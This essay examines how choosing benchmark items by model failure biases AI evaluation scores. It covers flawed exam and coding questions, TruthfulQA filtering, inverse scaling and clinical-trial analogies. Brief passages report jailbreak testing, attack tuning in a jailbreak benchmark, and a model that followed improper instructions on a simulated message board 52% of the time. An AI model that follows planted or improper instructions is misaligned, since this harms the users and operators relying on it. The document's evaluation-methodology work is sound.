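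The organizers argue that outside reviewers can easily reject a valid question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an important source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some answers come from a contributor's own experiments, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options. These are good reasons to use several reviewers and let the question's author reply. But even the organizers' lowest estimate is that about one question in seven is flawed.

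Those flaws matter more as models improve. If 15.4% of the questions are flawed and models never get credit for them, those questions make up 17% of the failures for a model that scores 8%, as o1 did, and 77% for a model that scores 80%.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all 2,500 questions, with help from models. They accepted 668 as published, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up 73% of the exam, but the share that is flawed may be smaller. Some repairs changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and many of the uncertain questions may be sound but hard to verify.

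Seven models scored between 8% and 20% on flawed text-only questions, and between 43% and 52% on the same questions after the experts had corrected the problem or the answer. Across all the text-only questions, scores rose by about 8 to 12 points. If results on the other questions didn't change, about a quarter of all the text-only questions must have needed a correction that affects scores.

The experts made the final decision on every repair, but they could see where models disagreed with the official answers, and models suggested some of the repairs. Scores would have risen for the wrong reason if a model's mistake had influenced a new answer key.

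### Coding tests that reject working code

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the result. In 2024, OpenAI cleaned up an earlier version of the benchmark by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 that passed. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

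OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the code. One imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different name would fail.
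- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

These percentages amount to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included details about that parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. This kind of leak breaks the formula's assumption, because a model that has memorized a solution can pass a flawed test. The last few points on the benchmark therefore partly reflect memorization.

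OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review using AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while a review by software engineers found 249.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the best model must have passed more than a quarter of them. The engineers picked weak tests, which can miss an incomplete fix, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Weak tests raise scores, and an audit of failed tasks alone would tend to miss them.

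### The physics audit

In September 2026, a team led by Yale University published *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, the audit of six physics benchmarks. Low scores on these tests didn't match physicists' experience with the models, so the team had faculty and graduate researchers check whether the models were really making mistakes.

The largest review of failures used the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that have no images. GPT-5.6-Sol got up to five tries at each question and failed every time on 98. The reviewers judged that 86 of these questions were flawed, that the model had made a mistake on 8, and that the grader had rejected correct answers on the other 4. One official answer was −√2, although the question asked for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The team removed the 86 flawed questions and ran the model again on the remaining 116. Its average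 score was 78.7%, compared with 47.3% on the original 202.

The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's results on all six benchmarks. The last three columns show what the reviewers found.

| Benchmark | Questions, before and after | Score before | Score after | Questions reviewed | Flawed | Right answers rejected | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
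| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

Grading errors pile up among a model's failures just as flawed questions do. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use fixed rules to compare answers, and these rules often rejected correct formulas written in a different form from the reference answer, such as *P*/(3√6) instead of √6*P*/18.

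Grading seems to have mattered most for CritPt too. The official solutions weren't available, so the reviewers worked out their own. Before they repaired any questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 they covered. Most of the rise from 32.3% therefore came from different grading and solutions, though some may reflect the 14 questions they didn't cover.

Some of the remaining failures were clearly the model's fault. In all four attempts at one question, it found the three required numbers but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) likewise found real failures after cleaning up questions from fifteen popular benchmarks. The best models of the time still got some elementary math word problems wrong. Before the cleanup, such mistakes were hard to pick out among the flawed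 questions.

### What an audit of failures leaves in

For four of the six physics benchmarks, the team reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The model had up to five tries on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and on PHYBench, and one try on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. The team never reviewed flawed questions that the model passed, so those questions stayed in the corrected test.

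Suppose a test has 140 sound questions and 60 flawed ones. A model answers 112 of the sound questions correctly and gets credit for 20 of the flawed ones. A full audit would remove all 60 flawed questions and give the correct score of 80%. An audit of failures removes only the 40 flawed questions that the model was marked wrong on, which leaves it with 132 points out of 160, or 82.5%. If the score comes from the same run as the audit, auditing only failures always inflates it, because every flawed question that remains counts as a success.

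The physics team calculated its corrected scores from new runs, so it is less certain whether the reported scores are too high or too low. If 20 of the 116 remaining exam questions are flawed and GPT-5.6-Sol always passes them, its accuracy on the sound questions is about 74%, and the reported 78.7% is too high. This is more likely when the model makes the same mistake as the answer key. If it passes those 20 only half the time, its accuracy on the sound questions is about 85%, and the reported score is too low. This is more likely when a question is ambiguous and the model has to guess what its writer meant.

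Nobody reviewed the 104 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had passed on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, suggests that many flawed questions could have stayed in. Experts reviewed all 50, including those the model had passed, and judged 30 flawed. The model had passed 61% of its attempts on the original set. Even if it had always passed the 20 sound questions, it must have passed at least 35% of its attempts on the flawed ones.

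When reviewers check only failures, wrongly calling a sound question flawed can also only raise the score, because it always removes a failure. Removing *any* 86 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had scored zero would have raised its score from 47.3% to about 82%. The rise to 78.7% is therefore not in itself evidence that the 86 questions were flawed, and that claim depends on the reviewers' judgment.

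That judgment was often difficult. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the 98 exam questions the model failed and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those cases, they disagreed on whether the question was flawed or the model was wrong, and a third reviewer decided. Even if the model was wrong on all 13, its corrected score would be at least 71%. The reviewers also saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by AI, which may have made them more likely to side with the model. The 71% figure doesn't account for mistakes that both reviewers made.

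The team says it reviewed only failures to save the experts' time, and acknowledges that the scores before and after come from different questions. It adds that for many of the removed questions, the model's solution was right and the official one was wrong. This is a good answer to the concern that the audit just threw out hard questions. The results of Zhai and colleagues also support it. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on their repaired exam questions and 43.3% on the whole corrected exam, so the repaired ones weren't unusually hard. But the team's answer doesn't address the flawed questions that GPT-5.6-Sol passed.

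Flawed questions can also make comparisons between models unfair. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 were nearly tied on the original exam questions, at 47.3% and 47.0%. After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol led 78.7% to 75.7%. The audit removed flawed questions only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed them, so a flawed question that it passed and Fable 5 failed still counts against Fable 5. This could account for the whole three-point lead.

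CMT-Benchmark gives the best evidence that the original scores were too low. The team asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the official solution. They repaired 29 of the flawed questions and removed only one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose by 26 points. The corrected 87.2% is a rough figure because it rests on 49 questions with one reviewer each, but selective reviewing can't explain the rise.

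An audit can also check a sample of the questions that look fine. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious questions, then checked both flagged and unflagged ones. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. If a benchmark had 500 flagged questions and 9,500 unflagged ones, those rates would mean about 405 bad questions among the flagged and 285 among the unflagged, so an audit of only the flagged questions would miss about 40% of the bad ones.

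## Hard tasks as evidence that a method works

Tasks that models fail are a natural place to try a new method, because they leave room for improvement. Researchers have also used such tasks to argue that models get worse as they get larger. In both cases, the choice of tasks can account for part of the result.

### BIG-Bench Hard and step-by-step prompting

BIG-bench contains 204 language tasks from 450 authors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of these tasks for BIG-Bench Hard, keeping only those on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater. They also dropped tasks for reasons unrelated to model scores, such as having fewer than 103 examples, more than three subtasks or no human scores, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*.

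Suzgun and colleagues used the 23 tasks to test chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt spell out the reasoning before each answer. They compared it with answer-only prompting, where the examples give just the answers. The table shows how often two models, OpenAI's Codex and Google's PaLM, beat the average human rater.

| | Codex | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only prompting | 5 of 23 tasks | 6 of 23 tasks |
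| Chain-of-thought prompting | 17 of 23 tasks | 10 of 23 tasks |

The tasks were selected because no model had succeeded on them in earlier results, so a comparison with those results would have credited chain-of-thought prompting with all 17 of Codex's successes. Compared with the new answer-only run, chain-of-thought prompting added 12 successes for Codex and 4 for PaLM. It also raised Codex's average score from 56.6% to 73.9%. Both averages come from new runs on the same tasks, so bad luck during selection can't explain the 17-point gain.

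Selection could still make the gain larger on these tasks than on others. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the tasks as chosen for low performance under standard prompting, which is the baseline here. Tasks that models already answered well without writing out their reasoning were unlikely to be included, and chain-of-thought prompting would probably help less on those. If it added 17 points on these 23 tasks and 3 points on 27 easier ones, the average gain across all 50 would be about 9 points.

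The gain also doesn't show why the method works. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* found that worked examples with faulty logic helped about as much on these tasks as examples with sound logic.

### TruthfulQA and the model used to filter it

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They reported that the largest models were generally the least truthful. But they had used the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, to choose many of the questions.

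They first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, and discarded those that this model consistently answered correctly. This left 437 filtered questions. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The paper gives average truthfulness scores for all 817 questions and for the 380 unfiltered ones, from which we can calculate the scores on the filtered ones:

| GPT-3 model | 437 filtered questions | 380 unfiltered questions |
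|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 29% | 38% |
| 1.3 billion | 30% | 32% |
| 6.7 billion | 22% | 26% |
| 175 billion (the filter model) | 14% | 28% |

The largest GPT-3 model scored well below the second largest on the filtered questions but slightly above it on the unfiltered ones. That second difference was under three points and could be chance. The claim that the largest model was the least truthful therefore depends on the filter.

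The broader trend of larger models scoring lower also appears on the unfiltered questions. The largest GPT-3 model scored 9 points below the smallest on these questions, compared with 12 points on the full set. The largest model also scored below the smallest in each of the other three families that Lin and colleagues tested. One of these, GPT-Neo/J, had training data similar to GPT-3's but was not used in the filtering. Its score on the unfiltered questions fell from 38% for the smallest model to 29% for the largest.

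The unfiltered questions aren't fully independent of the filter model, because Lin and colleagues wrote them after learning what fooled it. To check whether the phrasing itself confused large models, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. For example, a question about where fortune cookies originated became one about chocolate chip cookies. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions, so the phrasing probably wasn't the main problem.

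The scoring rule also matters. An answer counts as truthful if it says nothing false, so "I have no comment" gets full marks, as does "You smash a mirror" when the model is asked what happens if you smash a mirror. Small models gave more of these empty answers. If we count only answers that were both true and informative, the largest GPT-3 model beat the smallest by 18% to 14%, and the largest model also beat the smallest in the other three families. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which doesn't depend on how informative a model's own answers are.

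The filter also affected a comparison between prompts. Lin and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to avoid common myths and to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain. This raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by 31 points on the unfiltered questions and by 43 on the filtered ones. They had chosen the filtered questions using the same model with the ordinary prompt, so some of the extra 12 points probably came from selection. Most of the improvement came from uninformative answers, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

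Later models from Anthropic and DeepMind, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, reversed the trend, scoring higher on the multiple-choice version at the largest sizes. Each family also used new training methods or more carefully filtered data, so these results don't show that size alone solved the problem. Without one of those methods, Anthropic's models still got worse with size.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

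When larger models do worse on a task, researchers call it inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. Entrants had to submit a dataset and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organizers received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11.

In one winning task, a model must repeat a sentence that contains a typo. Small models usually copy the typo as instructed, while larger ones are more likely to correct it. In another, the prompt redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and the model must use the new value.

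To guard against misleading results, the organizers required at least 300 examples per task. Nine of the eleven winning tasks had more than 900, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the trends. The organizers also had people check samples of the answers, because a true-or-false test with its answers swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling. For every winning task, the checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers they checked.

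To avoid rewarding quirks of GPT-3, the contest's organizers tested submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. The results are good evidence that the trends weren't specific to GPT-3. But the organizers used these results to choose the winners, and gave entrants feedback between the two rounds, so the private models also influenced which tasks were selected. Models tested after the contest provide a more independent check.

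*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) checks this with larger models. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell as models grew, then recovered. When the prompt included one worked example, performance on every task either recovered at larger sizes or stayed flat. McKenzie and colleagues note that performance can also improve with size and then decline, as it did on a task that tests whether models follow instructions planted in their input.

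Choosing tasks because models fail on them makes later recoveries more likely. Suppose performance on many tasks dips at some model size and then recovers. A contest for inverse scaling will accept tasks on which the largest available models are still getting worse, and reject those on which performance has already recovered. Performance on some of the accepted tasks will then recover when someone tests a larger model, even if the original measurements were perfectly accurate.

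The contest therefore showed that inverse scaling happens, but not how common it is or how long it lasts. The 11 winners out of 99 submissions can't be used to estimate how often it occurs, because the entrants were looking for tasks that show it. The same limits apply to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which created tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

### Safety tests built around earlier models' failures

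AI companies use similar selection when they test new models for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI says it based the tests on cases where its "existing models were not yet giving ideal responses", and warns that error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It gave the same warning for GPT-5.2. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also has a section on these challenging prompts.

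The warning covers absolute scores, but selection can also affect comparisons between models. A test made from an older model's failures leaves out conversations where only the newer model fails, so the newer model can score better without being safer overall.

An improvement on such a test still shows that the newer model handles some known problems better, which is useful to a developer trying to fix them. The fairness of the comparison depends on which model's failures went into the test, and OpenAI doesn't specify this beyond "existing models". If the cases came from models before GPT-5.6 Sol, their selection doesn't guarantee that either Sol or Astra will do badly on them. If they came from Sol, Astra has an advantage because the cases were chosen for Sol's failures.

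Astra's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, have a clearer bias. OpenAI told attacker models to find prompts that got past earlier GPT models, then ran a fixed set of those prompts on Astra. OpenAI says this is why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected to have lower refusal rates. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training. This helps check whether Astra just learned to refuse one attacker's prompts, but it doesn't remove the bias, because that attacker was also targeting earlier models. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that could respond to its answers, and Astra still did better than earlier models.

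Another test measured how often an agent would follow improper instructions on a simulated message board. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI says it repeatedly revised this test to draw out bad behavior. If OpenAI used Sol to decide when the test was ready, those revisions account for some of Sol's 52% rate.

OpenAI also compared the two models on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's use. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehavior. This comparison covers a wider range of behavior than the message board test, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it better indicates how much safer Astra would be in OpenAI's everyday work.

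OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) allows a closer comparison between difficult cases and ordinary use. For the ordinary cases, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final response to each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations. It did the same with GPT-5.5 instead of using that model's original responses, so both models went through the same process.

On the difficult prompts about sexual content, Sol gave unsafe responses 5.2% of the time, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 5.6%. But in ordinary conversations, the estimated rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. A developer who looked only at the difficult prompts would have missed this increase. The evidence for the increase is modest, however, because OpenAI tested several categories without correcting for the higher chance of a false alarm that this creates.

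The results for gore showed the opposite pattern. Sol's safe response rate on the difficult prompts was 70.8%, down from GPT-5.5's 80.0%, but OpenAI found no significant change in ordinary conversations. All seven models' scores for gore match whole numbers out of 65, so the test probably had only 65 prompts. If so, the number of safe responses fell from 52 to 46, which could easily be chance.

### HealthBench Hard

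HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models handle health conversations. It scores responses against criteria written by physicians. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 of the test's 5,000 conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) describes these as selected for difficulty and reports that the leading models scored below 32% on them.

Some researchers test only on the hard subset of a benchmark. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), for example, evaluated a medical assistant on HealthBench's Hard subset because of its relevance to high-stakes situations. A gain there may matter a great deal to patients with complicated problems, but it doesn't measure how much better the assistant is at ordinary questions.

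OpenAI's results for Astra show how different the two gains can be. The results include a length adjustment because longer answers tend to score higher.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted | 57.0 | 58.3 | 1.3 |
| HealthBench, unadjusted | 55.6 | 56.9 | 1.3 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted | 33.1 | 36.6 | 3.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, unadjusted | 31.1 | 34.2 | 3.1 |

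By the unadjusted scores, Astra gained 3.1 points on the 1,000 hard conversations and about 0.85 on the other 4,000. HealthBench Hard dates from 2025, before either Astra or Sol came out, so neither model's failures determined which conversations it includes. The larger gain on hard conversations therefore doesn't mean that selection unfairly favored Astra over Sol, and it may reflect more room for improvement on those conversations.

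Adjusting scores for answer length can change which model ranks higher. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.5 scored 33.8 to Sol's 31.1 before the adjustment, but 31.5 to Sol's 33.1 after it, because GPT-5.5's answers were longer.

OpenAI now recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, for measuring progress. According to the abstract reproduced by Wizwand, its builders started with 15,079 candidate examples and made the share that were difficult for recent OpenAI models about 3.5 times as large. If 10% of the candidates were difficult, 35% of the final test would be. A model that scores 30% on difficult examples and 80% on the rest would then score 62.5% on the test and 75% on the full candidate set.

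Using OpenAI models' failures to select the test's tasks should put those models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. A version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians nevertheless beat all the other models tested, as well as human physicians. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain its lead over other companies' models, but it could exaggerate a later OpenAI model's improvement over the models used for selection.

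### Measuring the baseline again

When researchers choose tasks because a baseline failed on them, its recorded score on those tasks is bound to be low, so they should measure a new method's gain against a new run of the baseline. This is why the new answer-only runs matter so much for BIG-Bench Hard. Similarly, to evaluate factual errors, OpenAI collects conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a mistake, then runs both Sol and Astra on them. The original responses would be a useless baseline because users had flagged all of them as wrong.

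A new run removes the effect of bad luck during selection, but not of failures that the baseline tends to repeat, such as ResNet-50's on ImageNet-A. On TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues ran the filter model again with both prompts, and the helpful prompt's advantage was still 12 points larger on the filtered questions. To estimate the gain across the whole pool fairly, researchers also need to run both methods on tasks that the baseline didn't help to choose.

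## Designs that reduce the bias

### Measuring both methods again

Drug companies sometimes select by failure when they test a new drug on patients who didn't respond to an old one. Patients sometimes respond to a drug that failed them before, so giving all of them the new drug shows little. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (FDA, 2019), therefore recommends that in most cases researchers randomly assign these patients to the new drug or the one that failed.

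One trial enrolled patients with severe high blood pressure who hadn't responded to a combination of three drugs. Researchers gave 66 of them a new drug, captopril, and kept 30 on the old combination. After eight weeks, 36 of the captopril patients (55%) had responded, but so had 7 (23%) of those still on the old combination. Captopril's real advantage was therefore about 31 percentage points. In a similar trial, arthritis patients who hadn't responded to the painkiller celecoxib got either celecoxib again or a newer drug, rofecoxib. Both groups improved quickly and by the same amount. If every patient had taken rofecoxib, it would have seemed to work where celecoxib fails.

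The antipsychotic clozapine causes a potentially fatal blood disorder in more than 1% of patients, so its developer had to show a clear advantage over safer drugs. The trial enrolled hospital patients with schizophrenia who had a history of poor response to antipsychotics and had then failed to respond to six weeks of haloperidol. Researchers randomly assigned them to four weeks of clozapine or chlorpromazine, another older drug. On an overall rating of their condition, 71% of the clozapine group improved, compared with 37% of the chlorpromazine group. Neither group received haloperidol again, so the trial can't show how many patients would have responded to it on a second try. But it did show which drug doctors should try next, and the FDA approved clozapine for patients who don't respond to other antipsychotics.

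AI researchers can use one run to select targets and then compare the baseline with the new method on fresh runs. They can run both methods on every selected target, starting from the same model each time, so they don't need random assignment. This removes the effect of luck during selection, but it requires running the baseline again on the selected targets.

The new runs need to give each method the same number of tries per request. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. With one response per request, a judge model counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, it counted at least one success on half of the requests. If someone chose Llama 2 as a target because plain requests had failed on it, and then gave a new attack 100 tries per request, the attack would have to succeed on more than half of the requests to show any advantage. Some of the successes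 with plain requests may be judging errors, since a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one out of 100 such responses.

Researchers can also check that a failure repeats before they select on it. In a trial of patients who had coughed on one type of blood pressure drug, researchers first gave them a drug of that type, lisinopril, and enrolled only those who coughed again. They then randomly assigned 84 patients to lisinopril, a new drug, or a drug that doesn't cause coughing. The share who coughed was 97% on lisinopril, 18% on the new drug, and 21% on the third. The second screening had removed nearly all the patients who had first coughed by chance. Researchers building a question set can similarly include only questions that a model fails several times, but this costs more and makes the set even less like the pool it was drawn from.

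Neither remedy makes the selected set representative. The FDA warns that a new drug's advantage in patients an old one didn't help doesn't show that it is better for patients in general. Suppose the old drug works for 80% of patients, and the new one works for half of the other 20%. If the new drug also works for everyone the old one helps, it works for 90% overall. If it fails one in eight of those patients, it works for 80% overall, the same as the old drug. A trial in patients the old drug didn't help would give the same result in both cases.

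### Testing a sample of the discarded questions

Researchers can test a new model on a random sample of the questions that the filter removed to estimate how it does on the rest of the pool. The table uses the earlier example, in which the filter model answers 80% of the questions correctly and the builder keeps only the ones it missed.

| Part of the pool | Share of the pool | Filter model | New model |
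|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Discarded | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Whole pool | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The new model's full-pool score is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90%, or 80%, so the two models are equally accurate. Builders don't need to run the filter model again. They only have to publish the share of the pool it answered correctly, which is its full-pool score.

The sample of discarded questions can be fairly small. In a pool of 1,000 questions, testing the new model on all 200 kept questions and 100 of the 800 discarded ones gives a full-pool score with a standard error of about 2.2 points. Testing 200 discarded questions instead reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points. If only the full-pool score matters and the number of test questions is fixed, about 70% of them should come from the discarded part, since it makes up most of the pool.

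When companies select patients by a biological marker that predicts who will respond, the FDA also encourages them to include some patients without the marker in most trials, unless there is good reason to think the drug won't work for them. A trial doesn't have to enroll the two groups in their natural proportions, but readers need to know those proportions to judge the drug's effect in the whole population. Likewise, if the filter in the table had kept half the pool instead of a fifth, the new model's scores of 40% and 90% would average 65%.

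This method requires builders to save the discarded questions and verify their answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, expert reviewers saw only the questions that had passed the model filter. Discarded questions probably have fewer wrong official answers, because a model gave the same answer, but the model and the question's writer may have made the same mistake. The method also can't recover an ordinary full-pool score for a dataset like ANLI, whose writers changed their questions in response to the filter model.

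When researchers choose target models because an existing attack fails on them, they leave out the models on which it works. Testing the new attack on a random sample of the omitted models would show whether it fails where the old one succeeds.

### Keeping filter models out of the comparison

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight open-weight models gave unsafe answers with and without jailbreak attacks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, chose the models mainly by popularity. It ranked eligible models by downloads over the previous month and took at most one per developer in each of two size classes. The choice of targets therefore did not depend on whether any attack had succeeded or failed against them.

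MLCommons also excludes models that helped to write the attack prompts, tune the attacks or judge the answers. Maple and colleagues explain that attacks tuned partly on a model could put it at an unfair disadvantage. The benchmark therefore can't score the excluded models, even though people may want to compare them.

This rule should have excluded Qwen2.5-7B, which had helped generate the prompts for one attack and was one of three models used for tuning. The team noticed only after running the benchmark, and kept the model with a warning that attacks may appear too effective against it. If *R* is its unsafe-response rate across the 11 attacks, removing the attack it helped write could lower that rate by at most (1 − *R*)/10, or 6 percentage points at *R* = 40%. This limit covers only that attack, but tuning on Qwen could have affected all 11.

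To tune each attack, the team tried various settings on about 15 development prompts and kept those with the highest success rates on Gemma 2, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B. The final results came from other prompts, so they exclude any lucky successes that helped a setting win. The team may still have chosen the wrong settings, because with one response per prompt from each model, a setting with a true success rate of 30% would beat one with a true rate of 40% about 13% of the time.

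Picking the most successful settings also means that the benchmark measures attacks near their best rather than typical attempts, which is reasonable for a test of resistance. But attacks with these settings may work better against the three models used for tuning than against others, and newer models from the same developers could share this disadvantage. Two of these newer models, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, show no sign of a large effect, since they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

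MLCommons also chose the harmful requests partly by how models responded. It ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems, kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely, and then favored the ones that most systems answered safely. Human reviewers picked the final 264. Favoring prompts that most systems answered safely left room for attacks to raise the unsafe-response rate, which rose on average from 11.1% to 18.7%. It rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crimes but fell from 20.3% to 17.7% for sexual content, where the models already did badly. The average increase of 7.6 points might have been smaller on requests that models more often answer unsafely without an attack.

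The same automated judge scored the responses to plain requests and to attacks, but its mistakes cancel out only if they are equally common in both. In a check against human labels, the judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. In the benchmark, it flagged only 18.7% of all responses under attack, so it must have made this mistake much less often there. Its error rate evidently varies with the kind of response.

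### Letting every model act as a filter

When researchers can't leave the filter model out, they can use every model in the comparison as a filter. Take the earlier case where model A answers 80% of a pool correctly, model B answers 70%, and the correlation between their scores is 0.5. In a pool of 1,000 questions, the counts are:

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 652 |
| Only A right | 148 |
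| Only B right | 48 |
| Both wrong | 152 |

If the builder keeps only the 200 questions that A missed, B looks 24 points better. If the builder keeps every question that *either* model missed, the test has 348 questions, of which A got 148 right and B got 48. A leads by 100 questions, as it does on the full pool, because both models got the discarded questions right. The lead grows from 10 percentage points to 29, so the test still exaggerates the gap, but it ranks the models correctly.

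Keeping the questions that at least one model missed gives an easier test than keeping only those that every model missed, as Humanity's Last Exam did for exact-answer questions. The easier design requires running each model on the whole pool, and it doesn't make the test fair for models that come out later. A new model's score is too high if the model would miss some of the discarded questions, so it also has to take the whole pool, and the questions it misses have to be added to the test.

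In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead had eight models take turns writing the questions. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven answered it. A question counted only if its writer's own answer survived criticism from the other models. When two models disputed an answer, the other six judged the dispute, and if they weren't unanimous, human experts decided.

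No model answers the questions it wrote, so each takes a slightly different test. Marro and colleagues adjust for this by estimating each question's difficulty from which models failed it. Their ranking correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. This is encouraging, but the eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and models that differ so much in ability are easy to tell apart. An answer also counts as correct if nobody proves it wrong, so an answer with a mistake that all the models overlook gets full credit. The experiments cost about $3,300 in model fees, including early trials, and the human experts spent about 90 hours on them.

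### Adjusting for difficulty

Educational testers use item response theory to compare students who took different exams. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*). A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is 1 higher has a 73% chance.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores to estimate the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks on one scale. The method can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark, and a low score on a hard benchmark doesn't automatically count as low capability.

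They warn that the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably overestimated, because few models do well on them. Scores near zero are weak evidence of how hard a test is. In the simplest form of the statistical model, an AI model whose capability is 3 units below a test's difficulty scores about 5%, and one 4 units below scores about 2%. On 100 questions, that is five right answers versus two, a difference that could easily be chance. Tests built from failures are especially prone to this problem because models score so low on them at first.

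The method also assumes that one number describes a model's capability. A filter model breaks this assumption because it does worse on the test it was used to filter than its other scores would predict. Ho and colleagues interpret gaps between predicted and actual scores as weak evidence of specialization. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that includes images. A filter model's low score could be mistaken for weakness in the test's subject, so analysts need to know which models were used to filter each test.

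Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, study how the mix of easy and hard questions affects a comparison between models. They place each question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and define a benchmark's mismatch as the average distance its questions would have to move to match the mix that users care about. They prove that the benchmark can misstate one model's lead over another by at most *L* times the mismatch, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the lead changes with difficulty. If the true lead is larger than this bound, the ranking can't reverse.

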